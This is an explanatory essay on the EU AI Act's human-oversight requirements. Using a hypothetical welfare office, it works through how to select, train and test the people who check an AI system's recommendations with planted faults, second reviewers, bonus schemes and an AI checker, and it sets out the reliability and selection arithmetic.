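The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to find overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer is otherwise free to organise the work as it likes.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because an overseer could define the bias correctly in an exam and still show it at work. The experts who checked an AI's scores for teaching videos knew that the AI could be wrong, but they still accepted more than half of the planted errors.

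The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but the technical standards were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

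The same regulation weakened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Employers must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The requirement that overseers be competent did not change.

A European standard may eventually explain how to meet it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the German standards body, has clauses on testing for automation bias, on training material, and on the competence of people who review biometric matches. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until October, so the wording may still change. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has issued practical recommendations to use in the meantime.

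Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer attended a course, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the overseer catches faults.

### What counts as effective oversight

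An experiment needs a definition of success, and there are several. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives two in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person actively improves decisions rather than being a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm.

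The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine, among other things, how heavily operators depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because perfect overseers would also agree that often with a system that was right 95% of the time. The auditors would need to know how often officers agreed when the system was wrong.

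Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which can be impossible if the job is dull enough.

A test with planted faults mostly measures the second of these, knowledge. It would not have revealed the problem in Poland's employment offices, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

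Langer, Baum and Schlicker focus on whether people detect errors, so a researcher following their approach would measure an overseer's sensitivity and criterion. To measure how well an overseer detects unfair outputs, the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness, because a decision can be fair by one standard and unfair by another.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe monitoring as signal detection, which requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then requires someone able to act and an action that is feasible at the time.

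Reducing harm is the right goal, but serious harms may be too rare to use for comparing overseers. If one occurs in every 10,000 cases, an office that handles 5,000 cases a year will see one every two years on average. Counting the planted faults each overseer finds is a practical substitute, as long as overseers also have the time and authority to act on what they find.

### Analysing the job and building the test

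Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant claims, and staff check each recommendation before it takes effect. The numbers in this example are illustrative, though a few come from experiments on other tasks.

The office would begin by listing the mistakes the system makes and the evidence that would expose each one. For example, the system might ignore a tax record that contradicts a claimant's declared income, or apply last year's income limit. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this kind of analysis, covering the task, the system's known failures, the people involved and their authority. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

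Some faults won't need a person to catch them. For example, a simple program can check that the system used this year's income limit, so the office should automate that check and leave that fault out of the test.

The analysis should also cover which mistakes are worse. The EDPS contrasts a bank wrongly flagging a payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a missed breast cancer, which can kill. The welfare office has to decide how many needless delays it will accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, and then tell its staff, because this number determines how readily they should object.

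The test is a work sample. Applicants check past recommendations, some of them faulty, with the same records and time that staff have. The office can use real errors, because the Act requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Applicants must say what is wrong with a recommendation, so that a lucky guess does not count as a detection. The correct recommendations are included to measure how often applicants raise false alarms.

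The number of faults depends on how consistent people are from one fault to the next. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability, R, of a test with k faults:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between people's results on two single faults. If r is 0.1, the number of faults required for a reliability of 0.8 is:

k = R × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − R)] = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36

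This is the curve that Kadlec and colleagues found, with C equal to 9. An r of 0.1 is a reasonable guess, because success in the two rounds of the coding-agent experiment had a correlation of about 0.11. But that experiment was small, and the office would need 16 faults if r were 0.2 and 76 if it were 0.05.

The test has 36 faults and 64 correct recommendations. At four minutes each, it takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, and many applicants would refuse to take it. A version a quarter as long, with 9 faults and 16 correct recommendations, takes 1 hour and 40 minutes and has a reliability of 0.5.

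### What selection would gain

The expected gain from hiring by test is the product of three numbers:

gain = validity × selection intensity × spread

Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of those hired exceeds the average of all applicants. It is 1.40 when the top fifth are hired. The spread is the standard deviation of people's true performance on the job. The example takes its validity, 0.41, from the link between X-Ray Object Recognition Test scores and screeners' performance at work. Hiring the top fifth therefore raises average performance by 0.41 × 1.40, or 0.57 standard deviations.

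If reviewers catch 40% of faults on average, with a spread of 15 percentage points, the people hired would catch about 49%, a gain of 8.6 points. The 40% average is close to the share caught by programmers who checked a coding agent's silent defects. These assumptions are consistent with the length of the test, since a spread of 15 points around 40% implies an r of about 0.09 if all the faults are equally hard.

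| Faults caught by those hired | Top half hired | Top fifth hired | Top tenth hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity 0.20 | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Validity 0.41 | 45% | 49% | 51% |
| Validity 0.60 | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Even with a very good test and many applicants to choose from, the selected overseers still miss more than four faults in ten. The true validity could also be well below 0.41, because that figure comes from a very different task.

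The short test takes a quarter of the time of the long one and gives about four fifths of the benefit. This is more than its reliability suggests, because validity falls only with the square root of reliability. If the long test has a validity of 0.41, the short one has about 0.32, and hiring the top fifth with it gains 6.8 points instead of 8.6.

A nine-fault test would be a bad way to judge one person, though. Someone who catches 40% of faults on average will score between about 24% and 56% on most nine-fault tests. With 36 faults, the range narrows to about 32% to 48%. The office could give everyone the short test and only the finalists the long one.

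To find out whether the test predicts anything, the office would have to hire some people without looking at their scores, as an airport would. If the true correlation is 0.41, about 45 recruits would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then the estimate would be rough, because an observed correlation of 0.41 among 45 people is compatible with a true correlation from 0.13 to 0.63. Few offices hire that many overseers, so several would have to pool their results.

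### Training, and planted faults at work

The new staff then need to learn the system's weaknesses. The EDPS recommends teaching overseers how the system works, what they can do to correct it, and what its failures look like. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. It also suggests that, when there is time, people make their own decision before they see the system's.

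At the welfare office, a trainee might work through 100 old claims and find out after each one whether the recommendation was wrong and, if so, which record would have shown it. Like the successful mine-detection courses, the training would teach a specific technique, such as comparing declared income with the tax record for every claim.

To see whether the course works, the office could randomly choose half of the staff to take it first, then test everyone on faults none of them have seen before. Reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50% would take about 45 people in each group, each tested on 36 faults. That improvement would be slightly larger than the gain from selection.

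How much selection adds to the gain from training depends on how training changes the differences between people. If everyone improves by ten points, selection still adds 8.6 points and the office ends up near 59%. If training also reduces the spread from 15 points to 5, selection adds only about 3.

The office can keep planting faults after training. The EDPS suggests that overseers of automated decisions could have an equivalent of the airports' threat image projection. The office's software would occasionally replace a correct recommendation with a faulty one and immediately tell the reviewer whether they had caught it.

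Unlike a missed fictional gun, which harms nobody, a planted refusal could cost a real claimant their rent money. The software must therefore restore the correct recommendation before anything happens to the claim, whatever the reviewer decides.

If each reviewer checks 100 claims a week, two of which contain a planted fault, each will have encountered 36 planted faults after 18 weeks and about 100 after a year. A year's results would have roughly a two-in-three chance of estimating a person's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. The planted faults should also help reviewers catch real ones by weakening the low-prevalence effect.

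If the planted faults look artificial, reviewers will learn to spot them, and their scores will be a poor measure of how well they detect real faults. The office can guard against this by having senior staff re-examine a random sample of claims. That sample also shows how many objections were false alarms. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and may overlook errors that mainly affect a small group, so the sample should include enough claimants from each group.

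### Adding a second reviewer

The office could have two people check every recommendation instead of looking for better reviewers. It would stop any recommendation that either person doubts. Suppose the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If each catches 40% of faults, both miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so together they catch 64%. False alarms also increase. If each wrongly objects to 10% of correct recommendations, the pair objects to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

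The table shows what this means for 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them faulty.

| | Faults caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One average reviewer | 20 | 95 |
| One reviewer from the top fifth | 24 | 95 |
| Two average reviewers | 32 | about 180 |
| Two reviewers from the top fifth | 37 | about 180 |

Adding a second reviewer increases detection much more than selection does, but part of that gain comes from objecting more often. A single average reviewer in this example has a d' of 1.03. If that person objected more readily, until their false-alarm rate matched the pair's 19%, the equal-width model predicts that they would catch 56% of the faults. So instructing one reviewer to object more readily might provide about two thirds of the second reviewer's benefit, at no extra salary.

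The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers miss different faults. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. One reviewer still catches 40% overall. Two catch 91% of the easy faults but only 19% of the hard ones, or 55% overall, so the second reviewer adds 15 percentage points instead of 24.

Real faults can differ this much, as the refund and timetable programs did in the coding-agent experiment. In the extreme case, a second reviewer adds nothing because everyone misses the same fault, as the teaching experts did with the mistake about DNA. The office would do better to pair people who know different things, perhaps a tax specialist with someone who understands disability benefits.

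The way reviewers work can also make them less independent. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checking, where the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, from parallel checking, where neither sees the other's. Parallel checking keeps the first judgement from influencing the second, but each reviewer may still be less careful because someone else is checking too. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template to a hiring arrangement with two official overseers, so they called for clearer roles.

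### Cost, fairness and changing faults

Selection is probably the cheapest way to catch each extra fault. To hire ten people from 50 applicants, the office would need 83 hours of applicants' time with the short test or 333 with the long one. A reviewer who checks 5,000 claims a year, 5% of them faulty, encounters 250 faults. Selecting with the long test adds about 21 catches a year for each person hired, and selecting with the short test adds about 17. A second reviewer adds 60 if the pair is independent, but requires another salary and raises about 430 extra false alarms.

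The test takes expert time that is easy to overlook, because experts must prepare the faults and confirm that the "correct" recommendations really are correct. An agency with hundreds of reviewers could spread that work across all of them. An office that hires one reviewer every few years should probably skip the test and could put the money into training.

Selection can also disadvantage some groups of applicants. If the office's cut-off admits 20% of one group, and another group scores half a standard deviation lower on average, only about 9% of the second group would pass. The gap might reflect a real difference in preparation for the job, or something irrelevant, such as idiomatic English in the test or a tighter time limit than staff face. The office should remove irrelevant difficulties, make adjustments for disabled applicants, and check whether people from different groups with the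 same score do equally well at work.

An overseer's attitude to fairness also matters, and a test of how well they find factual errors may not reveal it. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the welfare office wants overseers who catch discrimination, it has to include discriminatory recommendations in the test, and then in the training.

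The test will also go out of date. A new version of the system may handle income correctly and start misreading medical certificates, and applicants would then earn marks for finding mistakes that no longer happen. The office could reuse the same 12 of its 36 faults every year to compare scores over time, and replace the others whenever the system changes. It would need to keep the reused faults secret.

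Overseers' skills can change as well. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task and may lose the expertise they need to check its output. Regular retesting would show whether this was happening, and letting staff decide some claims without the system might slow the loss.

Careful selection cannot make every oversight job feasible. When several AI systems act on one another's output, their behaviour may be too fast or too complex for anyone to check as it happens. Gaube and colleagues think such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

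### Paying people to check

People who try hard on a selection test may not try as hard on the job for years, especially if their employer rewards speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many let them through without a proper check. The EDPS blames internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and better reviewers would have faced the same targets.

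Rewarding good results instead is harder than it sounds. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have found that paying people to check AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how this can happen.

Suppose a reviewer would want €2 for the effort of checking a claim properly. The office cannot see this effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final decision is right. If 10% of recommendations are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 90% of the time, while one who checks and catches 40% of the faults is right 94% of the time. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 4 percentage points, so the bonus has to be €50 to make the effort worthwhile, and the office pays it on almost every claim.

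| Share of recommendations that are faulty | Decisions right without checking | Decisions right with checking | Bonus needed | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94% | €50 | €47 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.4% | €500 | €497 |

As the system improves, more of the reward goes to reviewers who were right because the AI was right. No office would pay €497 per claim, so it would either motivate its reviewers another way or stop expecting them to check.

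The office could also pay reviewers for catching planted faults, because it knows exactly which claims contain them. If 2% of claims have a planted fault and careful reviewers catch 40% of those, a bonus of €250 for each one caught is enough to make the effort worthwhile. This costs an average of €2 a claim, however good the AI becomes. The office would have to deduct something for false alarms, or reviewers could collect the bonus by objecting to every claim. The scheme also fails if reviewers can tell planted faults from real ones.

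Many people would check carefully without a bonus if they had the time and their managers supported them. The EDPS puts much of its emphasis on working conditions such as stable contracts, enough time for each decision, and no fear of punishment for overriding the system. A target of one claim a minute limits how well staff can check.

### Sharing the checking with an AI

The office could also give part of the checking to a second AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this for fact-checking AI output. They used the AI checker's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating when it was not. This combination was more accurate than either the AI or the person alone.

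Suppose an AI checker is confident about 70% of claims and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the others. It is right 84.5% of the time overall. A person who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of claim is less accurate overall, but more accurate on the claims the AI is unsure about. If the person judges only those claims, the two together are right 89% of the time, and the person has 70% fewer claims to judge. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the machine produces a short list of possible answers and hands the decision to a person only if the list has more than one.

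Jain and colleagues also gave people an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. The welfare office's assistant could therefore put the tax record next to the declared income and leave the reviewer to draw the conclusion.

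This arrangement changes whom the office should hire, because someone who does well on ordinary claims may not be the best judge of the ones that confuse an AI. The applicants' test should consist mainly of these confusing claims. The arrangement also means that nobody looks at a claim when the checker is confident and wrong, and a checker built on the same model as the original system may make the same mistakes. The office should still send its reviewers a random sample of the claims the checker was sure about, including some with planted faults.
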